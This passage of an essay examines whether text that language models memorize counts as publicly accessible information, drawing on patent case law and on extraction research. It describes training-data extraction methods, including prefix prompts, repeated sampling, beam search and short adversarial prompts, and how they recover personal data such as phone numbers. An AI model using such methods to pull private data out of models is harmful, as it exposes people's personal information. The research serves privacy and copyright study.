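# When Does Memorized Training Data Count as Publicly Accessible Information?

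## How public information ends up inside a model, and the three questions this raises

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The model mostly produces new sentences, but it can also reproduce some of its training text word for word, including long passages from books and the contact details of private people. Researchers call this memorization.

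Several areas of law have tests that depend on whether information is accessible to the public. A document the public could have found may defeat a patent, and a trade secret loses its protection once it becomes generally known. Judges and legislators mostly developed these tests with libraries, journals and websites in mind. The tests are hard to apply to a model that has memorized a document, because somebody with the right prompt may be able to extract the document even though it is not on display anywhere.

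### From web page to weights

One large source of training text is Common Crawl, an organization that has copied web pages in bulk for more than a decade. It says its crawler collects publicly accessible pages without logging in or going behind paywalls. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, the collection is neither the entire web nor a representative sample, and the automated process favors domains that many other sites link to. An obscure page may therefore never be included. Some developers have also used material that nobody had put on the open web with permission. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes one such collection, Books3, which holds about 200,000 ebooks from file-sharing networks.

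Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a set of numbers called weights, about 70 billion in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Given some opening text, the weights determine a probability for every token that could follow. In Lemley and Cooper's example, "cat" may have a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the".

During training, a program repeatedly takes a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. To generate text, another program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. The same prompt will in principle give the same output every time if the program always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), but the output varies if it draws tokens at random.

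Most passages change the weights only slightly, and those changes mix with the changes from similar text. A passage that appears many times pushes the weights in the same direction each time, until the model gives each next word in the passage a much higher probability than any alternative. The probability of generating a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so modest differences per token compound quickly. A model will produce a 50-token passage in about 60% of attempts if each token has a probability of 99%, but only about once in a quadrillion attempts if each has a probability of 50%.

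*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reports how repetition affected what GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, memorized. The model's training data included a page that listed links to the forum site Reddit, some of them dozens or hundreds of times. The researchers gave the model the start of such a link and sampled 10,000 continuations. The largest version of GPT-2 produced every tested link that appeared at least 33 times, and the smallest version produced none.

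Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment in *Hubble*, inserting book passages, artificial biographies and other texts into training data at random, between zero and 256 times each. Memorization depended on the number of copies relative to the size of the training data, so the same number left a weaker trace in 500 billion tokens than in 100 billion. Larger models needed fewer copies to memorize a text. When the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the model no longer had them memorized at the end.

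*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a 2025 survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, reports that models seldom memorize text that appears only once or twice in their training data. But Carlini and colleagues recovered the usernames of six people from a chat log that appeared in only one training document, and in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), some small experimental models memorized a new sequence after a single presentation. Developers can partly control how much a model memorizes. *Apertus* (2025) describes models whose developers left selected tokens out of the training corrections, and reports no verbatim memorization of test passages that appeared in training up to 128 times.

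### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

*The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) gives lawyers a definition under which a model has memorized a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. The reconstruction can use any technical means, including prompting. A near-exact copy can have a changed comma or an American spelling, but a summary does not qualify. The copy must be of a specific piece, which separates memorization from general learning. For example, when researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the name Ann Graham Lotz, it returned a slightly grainy version of one photograph from its training data. Another image generator produced Darth Vader getting into a bicycle accident in an English town. Cooper and Grimmelmann do not count the second image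 as memorization because, although the character is recognizable, no such picture existed to copy.

The definition comes from work on copyright, and "substantial portion" has to be applied carefully in other areas. A phone number is a tiny part of a web page, so for a privacy claim, the piece of training data has to be the number itself rather than the whole page.

Memorization in this sense is a property of the weights, and it exists once training ends, even if no one ever prompts the model. Extraction is when a user deliberately prompts the model to output memorized text. Regurgitation is when the model outputs memorized text, whether or not the user wanted it.

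These distinctions matter in an argument over the lawsuit *The New York Times* filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The newspaper showed that GPT-4 could output long passages of its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that one could find the same articles on a toothpick by measuring it precisely enough and translating the result, so perhaps somebody should sue the toothpick company. If Cowen is right, the copying happens in the prompt and the model is a neutral tool.

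Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that a capable model will repeat any text a user pastes in, whether or not the text was in its training data, so the repetition is not evidence of memorization. But the prompt can't explain the output when a short prompt yields far more text than it contains. Lemley and Cooper report that a snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was enough for Llama 3.1 70B to generate a near-exact copy of the 304-page book. They could not do the same with Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. That failure doesn't prove that the weights hold none of the book, because a different prompt or method might succeed.

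Deliberate extraction is also a poor guide to what ordinary users will see. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested three models whose training data is public, comparing prompts taken from the beginnings of training documents with everyday sentences that did not occur in the data. Their measure of near-verbatim copying was 4 to 57 times higher for the document beginnings, depending on the model and the data. When given no prompt or a single common word, the models often reproduced as much as they did from the document beginnings, though most of this was boilerplate such as software licenses and templates. The everyday sentences were controlled test inputs, not a sample of real queries, so the rate of regurgitation in actual use remains uncertain.

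### Open-weight and hosted models

Who can attempt an extraction depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as one from Meta's Llama family, and run it with any prompt, as many times as they like. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and people use it through a service such as ChatGPT or Claude. The provider sets the terms of use and can add filters that block a prompt or withhold an output, so a hosted model may have memorized text that no customer ever receives.

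Many hosted services can also search the web, which makes it harder to tell whether an answer comes from memorized training data. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, the journalist Matt Novak (2026) describes asking five chatbots for Novak's own number. ChatGPT gave one that had been correct for many years, apparently from a PDF of a 2016 records request. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all declined. If ChatGPT found the number by searching and reading that public document, the episode doesn't show whether the model had memorized it.

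### Three questions

Arguments about memorized data tend to run three questions together.

One question is whether the information was public when it entered the training data. Later events do not change the answer. Carlini and colleagues relied on the answer when they wrote that, because GPT-2's training data was public, their attacks were "not particularly severe".

Is the information still available from an outside source, meaning a place other than an AI model? The answer can change quickly. The same researchers found that GPT-2 had memorized content that had since disappeared from the linked web pages, and warned that such models could become "an unintentional archive for removed data". They could confirm this only because Google still held cached copies, so deleting a page does not necessarily remove every outside source. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion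 claims* describes a similar case, in which *The Atlantic* found many *New York Times* articles still in Common Crawl's archives despite a July 2023 removal request. Under some statutes, including California's SB 53 on advanced AI models, whether an outside source exists is decisive for certain outputs.

Whether releasing a model makes information public depends on whether the model memorized it, how hard it is to extract, and who can try. Models don't memorize most of their training data, so information that was once published may not have been memorized. If no outside source remains, the release may matter more, because the model could be the only remaining source.

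### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases show how far the answers can diverge.

The first is a passage from a novel on sale. The novel was public when a developer collected it, in that anyone could buy or borrow it, although the developer's own copy may have come from a pirated collection. Shops and libraries still supply it. Whether a model also makes it available varies from book to book, as *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* show. Since readers can get the text elsewhere, the issue is who may offer copies.

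The next example is a phone number from a personal page that its owner has since deleted. The number was public when the training data was collected, but it no longer has a public source unless an archive kept the page. A model might still have memorized it, but this is unlikely. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) gave models up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded each item of personal information in the training data. The largest model they tested completed about 20% of email addresses exactly. In small samples of US phone numbers, it completed only two of 61 written without the country code (3%) and four of 81 written with it (5%). The test also favored the snooper, since someone who can supply the text before the number has probably seen the page. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues were much less successful at recovering personal details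 when they supplied only a name.

In the third case, an employee leaks a company's process document to a forum, where it stays for a week. During that week, anyone could open the page, and a crawler could copy it without getting around any barrier. Whether this made the document legally public is less clear, because the employee had no right to post it. After the takedown, there is no source outside the model unless a reader or an archive kept a copy. Crawlers might well miss a single short-lived post, and a model that trained on it once would probably not memorize it. But it could happen. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 had memorized error logs that were no longer online, which a misconfigured web server had exposed until somebody fixed it. If the model is open-weight, the company also cannot recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

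The last case is a technical procedure whose steps are spread across several published papers. Each step was public when the training data was collected and still is, but no source outside the model gives the whole procedure. If a model can give it, memorization cannot fully explain why, because the assembled procedure never appeared in the training data. Even exact wording does not prove that a model copied a document. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a new model trained after every verbatim occurrence of 1,000 sequences had been removed from the training data. The model could still complete a significant fraction of them word for word. Models can also combine sources incorrectly. GPT-2 once generated an article about a real murder that named a victim of an unrelated shooting as the killer. But if a model combines the steps correctly, its release gives the public a procedure that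 was previously available only to readers who could find the papers and connect the steps.

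## How patent law decides that information is accessible to the public

Patent law has the most developed tests of public accessibility, because nobody can patent an invention that the public already has. Patent offices and courts compare each claimed invention with the prior art, meaning what was already publicly known or available. Section 102 of the US Patent Act bars a patent if, before the filing date, somebody had patented the invention, described it in a "printed publication", used it in public, put it on sale or made it "otherwise available to the public".

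The cases on hard-to-find documents mostly concern the phrase "printed publication". US courts do not read it literally and have applied it to posters, microfilm and web pages. Congress added "otherwise available to the public" in 2011, and courts have had few chances to interpret the amended section. Villasenor (2024), in *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards*, considers it reasonable to assume that "printed publication" still means what it did before the amendment.

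### The American test, step by step

The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, treats a document as a printed publication if people interested and ordinarily skilled in the subject could have found it with reasonable diligence. The party challenging the patent must prove this. A simple example is its decision in *In re Hall* (1986), which concerned a doctoral thesis about an enzyme. The thesis was in the library of Freiburg University in Germany.

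Under the law of the time, the thesis counted if it had been accessible more than a year before Leo Hall filed his patent application, which meant before February 27, 1978. (Current law uses the filing date itself, with a one-year grace period for the inventor's own disclosures.) The library received the thesis on November 4, 1977. The head of its loan department could not say exactly when the staff cataloged it, but judged that it was most probably available by early December. The court accepted the library's usual practice as evidence.

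The court then considered whether an interested reader could have found the thesis. The library let the public read the thesis and listed it in a dissertations catalog, which was part of the general catalog. Hall argued that one cataloged copy in one university library was not enough. The court disagreed, and did not require proof that anyone working on enzymes had gone to Freiburg to read it.

Finally, a reader must be able to make the invention from the document "without further research or experimentation". Hall had conceded that the claims would fail if the thesis counted as a printed publication, so the application failed.

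### Finding a document by its subject

A document in a library that is open to everyone is not necessarily publicly accessible in the legal sense. In *In re Bayer* (1978), a university library had received a master's thesis but had not yet cataloged or shelved it, and only the three members of the examining committee knew it was there. The Federal Circuit's predecessor court held that the thesis was not a printed publication.

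The Federal Circuit's *In re Cronyn* (1989) was a closer case. Three undergraduates at Reed College had written chemistry theses that anticipated a compound their professor later tried to patent. The college kept copies in two libraries, where anyone could read them. The chemistry library listed its theses by student name and title on about 450 cards, kept in a shoebox in alphabetical order by name. The court held that the theses were not accessible, because the only research aid was the student's name, which had no connection with the subject.

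A chemist could have read all 450 cards in an hour or two, and the titles of these three theses described their contents, so an exhaustive search would have found them. The court did not treat such a search as part of reasonable diligence. Judge Mayer dissented, arguing that shelving the theses in a public part of the library was enough to make them accessible, or at least enough together with the shoebox, and that the quality of an index was only one factor among several. The Federal Circuit has since agreed that a document can be accessible without an index, but it still looks for some way to get from the subject to the document.

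### Documents on temporary display

The Federal Circuit's *In re Klopfenstein* (2004) concerned 14 printed slides reporting that extruding soy fiber twice, rather than once, increases its effect on cholesterol. In October 1998, Carol Klopfenstein and two colleagues pasted the slides onto poster boards at a meeting of cereal chemists, where the slides were displayed for two and a half days. The next month, they were displayed for less than a day at Kansas State University. Nobody handed out copies, and the slides were never placed in a library or indexed in a database. When Klopfenstein and one of the colleagues applied for a patent two years later, they argued that the slides had not been published.

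The court replied that distribution and indexing are only proxies for accessibility. It gave the example of a billboard that describes an invention and stands for months where people in the field will see it, which is plainly public even though no one distributes or indexes it.

For a temporary display, the court weighed four factors:

- how long the display was up;
- how expert the intended audience was;
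- whether the presenters could reasonably expect that nobody would copy it;
- how easily a viewer could have copied it.

All of the factors went against the applicants. The slides were displayed for about three days in total to people who understood them. There was no notice against copying, and viewers were free to take notes or photographs. Most of the slides covered what people in the field already knew, so a viewer could record the new result by copying a few short bullet points.

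The factor about copying concerns inventors' incentives as well as whether the public could get the information. The court said that respecting an inventor's reasonable expectation that the information won't be copied helps preserve the incentive to take part in academic meetings. It said license agreements, non-disclosure agreements, anti-copying software and even a simple disclaimer could create such an expectation.

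### Documents online

A document on the internet can be open to anyone even though few people would come across it. The Federal Circuit considered such a document in *SRI International v. Internet Security Systems* (2008), a case involving a paper on detecting intruders in computer networks. Phillip Porras, who co-wrote the paper, emailed it to the program chair of a conference in August 1997 and put a backup copy on SRI's public file server for seven days. The file was called "ndss98.ps" and was in a subfolder named after the research project, EMERALD.

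The trial court held on summary judgment, without a trial, that the paper invalidated four SRI patents. The Federal Circuit set that ruling aside. It compared the posting to hanging posters at "an unpublicized conference with no attendees". The server had no index or search tool, and Porras had sent the full address even to the program chair, an expert in the field. There was no evidence in the record that anyone had retrieved the paper from the server, although the court noted that actual retrieval is not required.

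Judge Moore dissented on this point. The server was open to anyone, the paper was two folders down, and Porras had repeatedly directed colleagues to the server for papers on the project. Moore compared the subfolder to a shelf that a librarian has recommended, where a researcher would look at a book even if its title was obscure. Moore also argued that the question was whether someone researching the subject could have found the paper, not whether someone looking for that particular paper could have. The majority and the dissent applied much the same test but differed over what the evidence showed. Since the court sent the issue back for more evidence, the decision does not establish that seven days is too short.

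The Federal Circuit reached the opposite result in *Voter Verified v. Premier Election Solutions* (2012). Tom Benson had described an electronic voting booth in 1986 in the Risks Digest, an online periodical about computer safety. The periodical had been on the web since January 1995, and by 1999 it had published more than 100 articles on electronic voting. No evidence showed that any commercial search engine had indexed the site by the critical date, December 7, 1999. The court still held that the article was publicly accessible, because people interested in voting technology knew the site and its own search tool would have returned the article for words such as "vote" or "ballot".

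IPWatchdog's *Voter Verified* (2012) criticized the court for again discounting the requirement in *Cronyn* that an index be meaningful. The criticism seems overstated, because the search tool let a reader search by subject and the shoebox did not. More usefully, the article argues that a court should consider the search tools that existed when the document went online, not the better ones available by the time of the decision.

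Another web document, a graduate student's report on a university web page, failed the test in *Blue Calypso v. Groupon* (2016), which Villasenor discusses. A challenger can show that a search engine had indexed such a page, or offer other evidence that interested people would have found it. Groupon failed to do either, and the patent office (USPTO) cites the case as an example of a challenger not meeting the burden of proof.

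In the Federal Circuit's *Acceleration Bay v. Activision Blizzard* (2018), a computer science department had posted a technical report on its public website in November 1999. Visitors could list reports by author or year. The site also had a keyword search form for titles and abstracts, but the department's systems administrator didn't know how it worked and admitted that it might not have worked at all. A later search for keywords from the report's title and abstract returned nothing. The patent office's appeal board found that a researcher might at best have located the report by skimming potentially hundreds of titles, most on other subjects. The Federal Circuit upheld that finding and agreed that public accessibility requires more than "technical accessibility".

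The court contrasted this with *In re Lister* (2009), where databases allowed keyword searches of titles and the court had said that a reasonably diligent researcher could attempt several searches with different combinations of keywords. None of these decisions gives a much more precise measure of reasonable diligence than "several searches."

### The European tests

The European Patent Convention starts from a broader definition of prior art, which includes everything made available to the public before the filing date by written or oral description, by use or in any other way. A lecture without slides can therefore count as prior art in Europe, whereas the court in *Klopfenstein* noted that a purely oral presentation is not a printed publication in the United States.

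In decision T 1553/06 (2012), a board of appeal of the European Patent Office (EPO) set out a test for documents on the web. A document was available to the public if, before the filing date, people could find it with a public search engine using keywords related to the essence of its content, and it stayed at its address long enough for a member of the public to have direct and unambiguous access. A member of the public means someone with no duty to keep the content secret. If either condition fails, other evidence may still show that the document was available.

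A product can also disclose information when its maker sells it without publishing a description. In G 1/92 (1992), the EPO's highest body, the Enlarged Board of Appeal, held that the chemical composition of a product is prior art if the product is available to the public and a skilled person can analyze and reproduce it, even if nobody had a particular reason to analyze it. The board added that a product does not by itself disclose characteristics that appear only when somebody exposes it to specifically chosen outside conditions, because those characteristics depend on deliberate choices.

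In G 1/23 (July 2025), a dispute over a polymer used in solar cells, the Enlarged Board held that a product on the market is prior art even if skilled people could not have analyzed and reproduced it before the filing date. Technical information about the product that was already public is also prior art. The board reasoned that a skilled person can also obtain a product by buying it. It rejected the reading in some earlier decisions, which had taken G 1/92 to mean that a product nobody could reproduce was not prior art at all. How much an irreproducible product would teach a skilled person is a separate question.

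### Six elements of accessibility

These tests have different wording, but six elements account for nearly all of the facts that courts and boards considered.

| Element | What counts toward accessibility | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get access | Interested, skilled people with no duty of secrecy can reach the item, not only a few insiders | Cereal chemists at a meeting in *Klopfenstein*; only three committee members in *Bayer* |
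| How they find it | There is a route from the subject to the item, such as a catalog, a search tool or a well-known forum | A working search tool in *Voter Verified*; an index of names in *Cronyn* |
| Effort needed | Reasonable diligence is enough, without going through everything | Several keyword searches in *Lister*; hundreds of titles in *Acceleration Bay* |
| Restrictions on use | No agreement, notice or professional norm gives the inventor reason to expect secrecy or no copying | No ban on notes or photographs in *Klopfenstein* |
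| Duration | The item is there long enough, before the relevant date, for people to find it or take it in | Three days of posters in *Klopfenstein*; the second condition in T 1553/06 |
| Form | People can perceive the information and use it to make the invention | A readable thesis in *Hall*; a product open to analysis in G 1/92 |

Strength in one element can make up for weakness in another. The posters were displayed for only three days, but the cereal chemists needed just a few minutes to understand them. It is harder to compensate for an item being difficult to find. In *Bayer*, *Cronyn* and *Acceleration Bay*, a person who knew exactly where to look could have read the document, and the challenger still lost.

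Unlike in a privacy dispute, withdrawing a document also does not make an invention patentable again once it has become public. The slides in *Klopfenstein* had been down for nearly two years when the inventors applied, and they still barred the patent. If the same rule applied to the owner of the deleted phone number, the number would still count as public after the page was taken down.

### Could a model's memorized content be prior art?

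Tucker and Graham (2023), in *AI As Prior Art*, argue that a language model is prior art against later inventions if the public can prompt it over the internet and somebody archives it unchanged. A custodian could testify that nobody had retrained the model since a certain date, much as witnesses now vouch for archived web pages. Their argument concerns what a model can invent, not what it has memorized. A challenger would prompt the archived model with a problem already known in the field and compare the answer with the patent. Companies that often face patent suits might train, release and archive models for this purpose.

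Tucker and Graham consider randomness the most interesting objection. A journal article reads the same every time, but a model may give ten different answers to the same prompt. A challenger could run a script millions of times until one output contained every element of the invention. Tucker and Graham contrast a model that gives the invention in nine out of ten outputs with one that needs 20,000 attempts. Ten attempts with the second model would have about a 0.05% chance of producing the invention. US courts require clear and convincing evidence to invalidate a patent, and one lucky output during a lawsuit is poor evidence of what a skilled person would have seen years earlier.

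This objection does not always apply to memorized text. If the probability that a model generates a passage is close to 100%, the model will return the same passage nearly every time. If the probability is lower, whether the passage counts as accessible depends on the query budget, which is the number of attempts a person is assumed to be willing and able to make.

Even a reliable output does not make a document accessible if nobody would know which prompt to use. Public access to a model does not give the public access to every document it has memorized, just as an open library did not make the Reed College theses accessible. Many extraction experiments begin with a prefix from the document itself. In a patent case, such a prefix would resemble the full address that Porras sent to the program chair, because both work mainly for people who already know about the document. A prompt about the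 subject is more like the search tool in *Voter Verified*. If a food chemist asked a model how to increase the effect of soy fiber on cholesterol, and it reliably returned a memorized description of double extrusion, the case for accessibility would be strong. If it did so only occasionally, or mixed the right description with invented ones, the model would be closer to the unreliable search form in *Acceleration Bay*.

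The remaining elements depend partly on how the developer releases the model. People can take as long as they need with an open-weight model because they can keep their own copies, while a hosted model may change or disappear. When the court in *Klopfenstein* discussed license agreements and anti-copying software, it was concerned with the inventor's expectations. A hosted model's filters and terms of use might look like those measures, but they would protect an inventor only if they gave that inventor a reason to expect that the information would not spread.

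The form in which a model stores information should be a smaller obstacle. People can't read an invention directly from a model's weights, but they also need a machine to read microfilm comfortably, and microfilm has counted as a printed publication since *In re Wyer* (1981). However, a microfilm reader shows every page in order, and there is no comparable way to page through everything a model has memorized.

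For open-weight models, a challenger could also rely on the European rules on products. Under G 1/92, the challenger would not have to explain why anyone would have analyzed the model. The harder issue would be whether the memorized text is part of the product's internal structure or a characteristic that appears only under chosen outside conditions. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization supports the challenger because it places the copy in the weights. A patent owner would answer that a prompt is the kind of deliberate choice the Enlarged Board meant. G 1/92 and G 1/23 both concerned physical products, so neither decision resolves the issue.

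In most disputes the model would make no difference, because a challenger could cite the original document instead. The model matters when the original was never accessible enough, as may be the case with the leaked process document. That document was on a forum for a week, longer than the display in *Klopfenstein* and as long as the posting in *SRI*, so the result would depend on whether people in the industry read the forum or could have found the post by searching. If neither was true, a model that had memorized the document and returned it in response to questions about the process might make it accessible from the model's release date.

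To show that an invention is not new, a US challenger needs a single piece of prior art that contains every element of it. If the steps of a procedure are scattered across several papers, the challenger can use those papers only to argue that the invention was obvious, and must give a reason for combining them. A model that produces the whole procedure might serve as the single source, and Tucker and Graham expect juries to be more receptive to an argument that relies on fewer sources. But the model would have assembled this output rather than memorized it, so the objection about randomness would apply in full.

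### What patent offices and commentators have said

The USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sought views on related issues, but was explicitly not guidance. It concerned text that AI systems generate, often without human review, and did not mention memorized training data. Patent law presumes that the skilled person knows the relevant prior art, and the USPTO asked whether that presumption still makes sense for AI-generated disclosures that no human has reviewed. It also asked whether the volume of these disclosures could make prior art less accessible, because a diligent searcher might no longer find what is relevant.

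According to Ropes & Gray's *The Transformative Impact of AI on Patent Prior Art Searches* (2024), some commenters thought existing law was flexible enough, while others warned that the volume of AI-generated disclosures could block too many patents if the patent office presumed that every disclosure worked as described.

The website All Prior Art has been recombining the language of patents since at least 2016 to make ideas unpatentable, though its creator concedes that most of the results are nonsensical. Villasenor describes how a company could do the same with generative AI for an entire technical field, publish the output, and then use its one-year grace period to search the database and apply for patents on whatever looked valuable. Villasenor argues that such databases should not qualify as prior art. If that is right for text already on a website, the argument should be stronger for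 text that a model could generate but never has. Memorized text has a better case for counting as prior art, since it comes from a document that somebody wrote.

Crouch (2024), on the patent law blog Patently-O, is not worried by AI authorship if the work advances the field, but expects large numbers of mostly senseless publications to clog the patent system. Crouch also observes that other AI systems will have access to text that no human reads. This could eventually change what counts as reasonable diligence. If skilled people routinely search with AI, a document that only an AI system would find may be within their reach. Thomson Reuters' *Top 5 potential implications of AI generated prior art on patent law* (2024) takes the more conventional position that AI-generated content may not be usable as prior art if nobody disclosed it through public channels.

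By 2026, lawyers were also warning about information going into models. DLA Piper's *Before you prompt* (2026) describes language models as a potential new way to disclose an invention before applying for a patent. *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights* (Golan, Cowles and Chaclas, 2026) develops the argument under US law. If an inventor describes an invention to a consumer chatbot and the provider trains on the conversation, the model's answers to other people might later reflect the idea. A court might then find the idea accessible with reasonable diligence, even if the model gave it only in fragments or in different words. The disclosure could date from when another user receives the information, which would be very hard to trace, or from when the inventor submits the prompt.

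The argument about accessibility is weak without evidence from the model itself. A model is unlikely to have memorized a single conversation. Technical accessibility was not enough in *Acceleration Bay*, and the possibility of a model outputting the idea is even less than that. Golan and colleagues also point to a USPTO pilot program in which an AI tool found the ten most relevant pieces of prior art for an application, but searching for existing references is different from getting a model to reproduce its training data.

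Golan and colleagues' argument about confidentiality is more convincing, and does not depend on memorization. In *Egbert v. Lippmann* (1881), the Supreme Court held that even one person's use of an invention can be public if nothing restricts what that person does with it. Consumer chatbot terms generally let the provider keep and reuse what people type, so a court could find that an inventor who described an invention to a chatbot had disclosed it to a provider with no duty to keep it secret. Golan and colleagues note that the USPTO's November 2025 guidance on AI and inventorship left the disclosure question open. They advise inventors to file a provisional application, a relatively cheap way to secure an early filing date, before discussing an invention with a chatbot.

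## How memorization is measured

Whether a reasonably diligent searcher could get a document out of a model depends partly on how likely the model is to produce it. Researchers have measured that likelihood in several ways, mostly to study privacy and copyright. Most of the newer measures correct a fault in an older one.

The measures build on the generation probability, the chance that a model produces a given passage in one attempt from a given prompt. For a passage of L tokens, this is the product of the token probabilities (the vertical bar means "given"):

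P(passage | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(token L | prompt, tokens 1 to L − 1)

Anyone who has the passage and can see the model's probabilities can calculate the chance that the model will produce the passage from a given prompt, without generating any text. They run the prompt and the passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of the passage's tokens. This works even when the chance is far too small to observe by generating text repeatedly.

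The result also depends on how the program picks tokens. Many studies use top-k sampling with k set to 40, which draws at random from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. If any token in a passage falls outside the top 40 at its step, the passage's generation probability is zero.

### Exact continuations from a prefix

The most common measure is discoverable extraction. Researchers split a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, often 50 tokens (about 37 words) each. They give the model the prefix, use greedy decoding, and count the passage as extracted only if the output matches the suffix exactly. According to *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024), developers routinely report the share of passages extracted when they introduce new models. The test takes little compute because it needs only one output per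 passage.

The test for discoverable memorization assumes that the tester already has the start of the document. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues distinguished this from extractable memorization. Under their definition, which *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* quotes, training data is extractable if an adversary without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. If a model produces a passage only when given the text that precedes it, the passage is discoverable, but an outsider might never extract it.

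The 2023 definition doesn't limit how much work can go into finding the prompt, and it allows prompts that contain the text itself, so a model can meet it by copying from the prompt. Carlini and colleagues noticed the same loophole in their own definition when they studied GPT-2, and avoided it by using only short prefixes. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues pasted passages into the prompts of a chat version of OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. It repeated 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 from Wikipedia entries that appeared after its training ended.

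### Counting attempts

Greedy decoding can miss a passage that ordinary users would see often. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B, an open-weight research model. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix. The next token in the real text was the model's second choice, so the program picked a different one and the output diverged from the original. The standard test therefore counts this passage as not extracted, even though the model produces the whole suffix in 16.2% of attempts with top-40 sampling.

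Hayes and colleagues therefore ask how many attempts a user would need. If the chance of success in one attempt is p, the chance of failure is 1 − p, and the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. So:

Chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To reach a chosen level of confidence c, the user needs:

n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

For the Pythia passage, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one exact copy. When the probability p of an exact copy on each attempt is small, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts, or about 3,000 if p is one in 1,000. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched its predictions. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to diffusion language models, which don't have to generate text from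 left to right.

Hayes and colleagues deliberately do not specify how many attempts are reasonable, because a developer might accept that a generic phrase is easy to extract but not that personal information is. They suggest considering how much computing power an adversary has. They also note that one success in many attempts may be enough for a phone number or a credit card number, because the adversary can check it elsewhere. One success would be less useful for the leaked process document, since a competitor who had never seen the original might not be able to tell the right output from the wrong ones.

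### Near-exact copies

Requiring an exact match also leaves out copies with trivial differences. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) describe a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B produces exactly in 14.3% of attempts. It produces one slightly different version in 14.8% of attempts and another in 6.7%. All the versions they found within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token, have a combined probability of at least 71.6%, about five times the figure for the exact text.

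The near-verbatim probability is the sum of the probabilities of all versions of the passage within the chosen number of edits. There are too many versions to calculate this sum exactly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions with at most two tokens replaced. Estimating the sum by sampling can take about 100,000 outputs per passage.

The paper uses a form of beam search, which keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and extends all of them. It then adds up the probabilities of the results that are close enough to the original. The search may drop some close versions, so the true probability is at least this total. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 ordinary outputs. It works well for memorized text because such text stays near the top of the model's ranking at almost every step. Even a 50-token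 passage with a probability of only 0.1% must average about 87% per token.

The results depend heavily on the measure used. The table shows the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data that counted as extracted.

| How the researchers scored a passage | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% per attempt | 1.42% | 2.57% |

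The rates for Wikipedia text from after the training cutoff stayed near zero. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* passed the 0.1% mark only when near-exact versions counted. The probability of the exact text was zero for 1,289 of them. For one such passage, the model's version differed from the original by a space after a dash, and the model produced a near-exact version at least 77.7% of the time.

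How closely the output must match the training text should depend on the legal claim. A misplaced space does not matter to someone reading a novel, but one wrong digit makes a phone number useless, and one wrong temperature might make a process document useless too.

### Short prompts for long texts

Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed a different kind of measure in 2024, the adversarial compression ratio. A program searches for the shortest prompt, often gibberish, that makes the model produce a target text. The ratio is the target's length divided by the prompt's length, and a ratio above 1 counts as memorization. They reason that a prompt shorter than the text can't have supplied all of it, so the model must have supplied the rest.

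Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that a model can also produce text because the text is predictable. Using Llama 2 13B, they found a 14-token prompt for Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", a ratio of 1.21. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, a ratio of 1.05. The remark therefore counted as memorized, even though Brunson made it long after the model was trained and the model could not have seen it.

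The counterexample is valid but fairly weak. The Brunson prompt contained several words of the remark, including "allowed", "worst" and "possible scenario". The researchers also had to relax the test, because in 11 of 16 runs the prompts that the original software accepted did not produce the target. Schwarzschild and colleagues had run their own checks, and no random strings or news articles from after the training cutoff passed. However, they ran those checks only on Pythia models, not on the models behind their main results. The example shows that a ratio slightly above 1 is not enough to show memorization. Predictability would be a much less likely explanation if a prompt of a few words produced a whole page.

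### Comparing with text the model never saw

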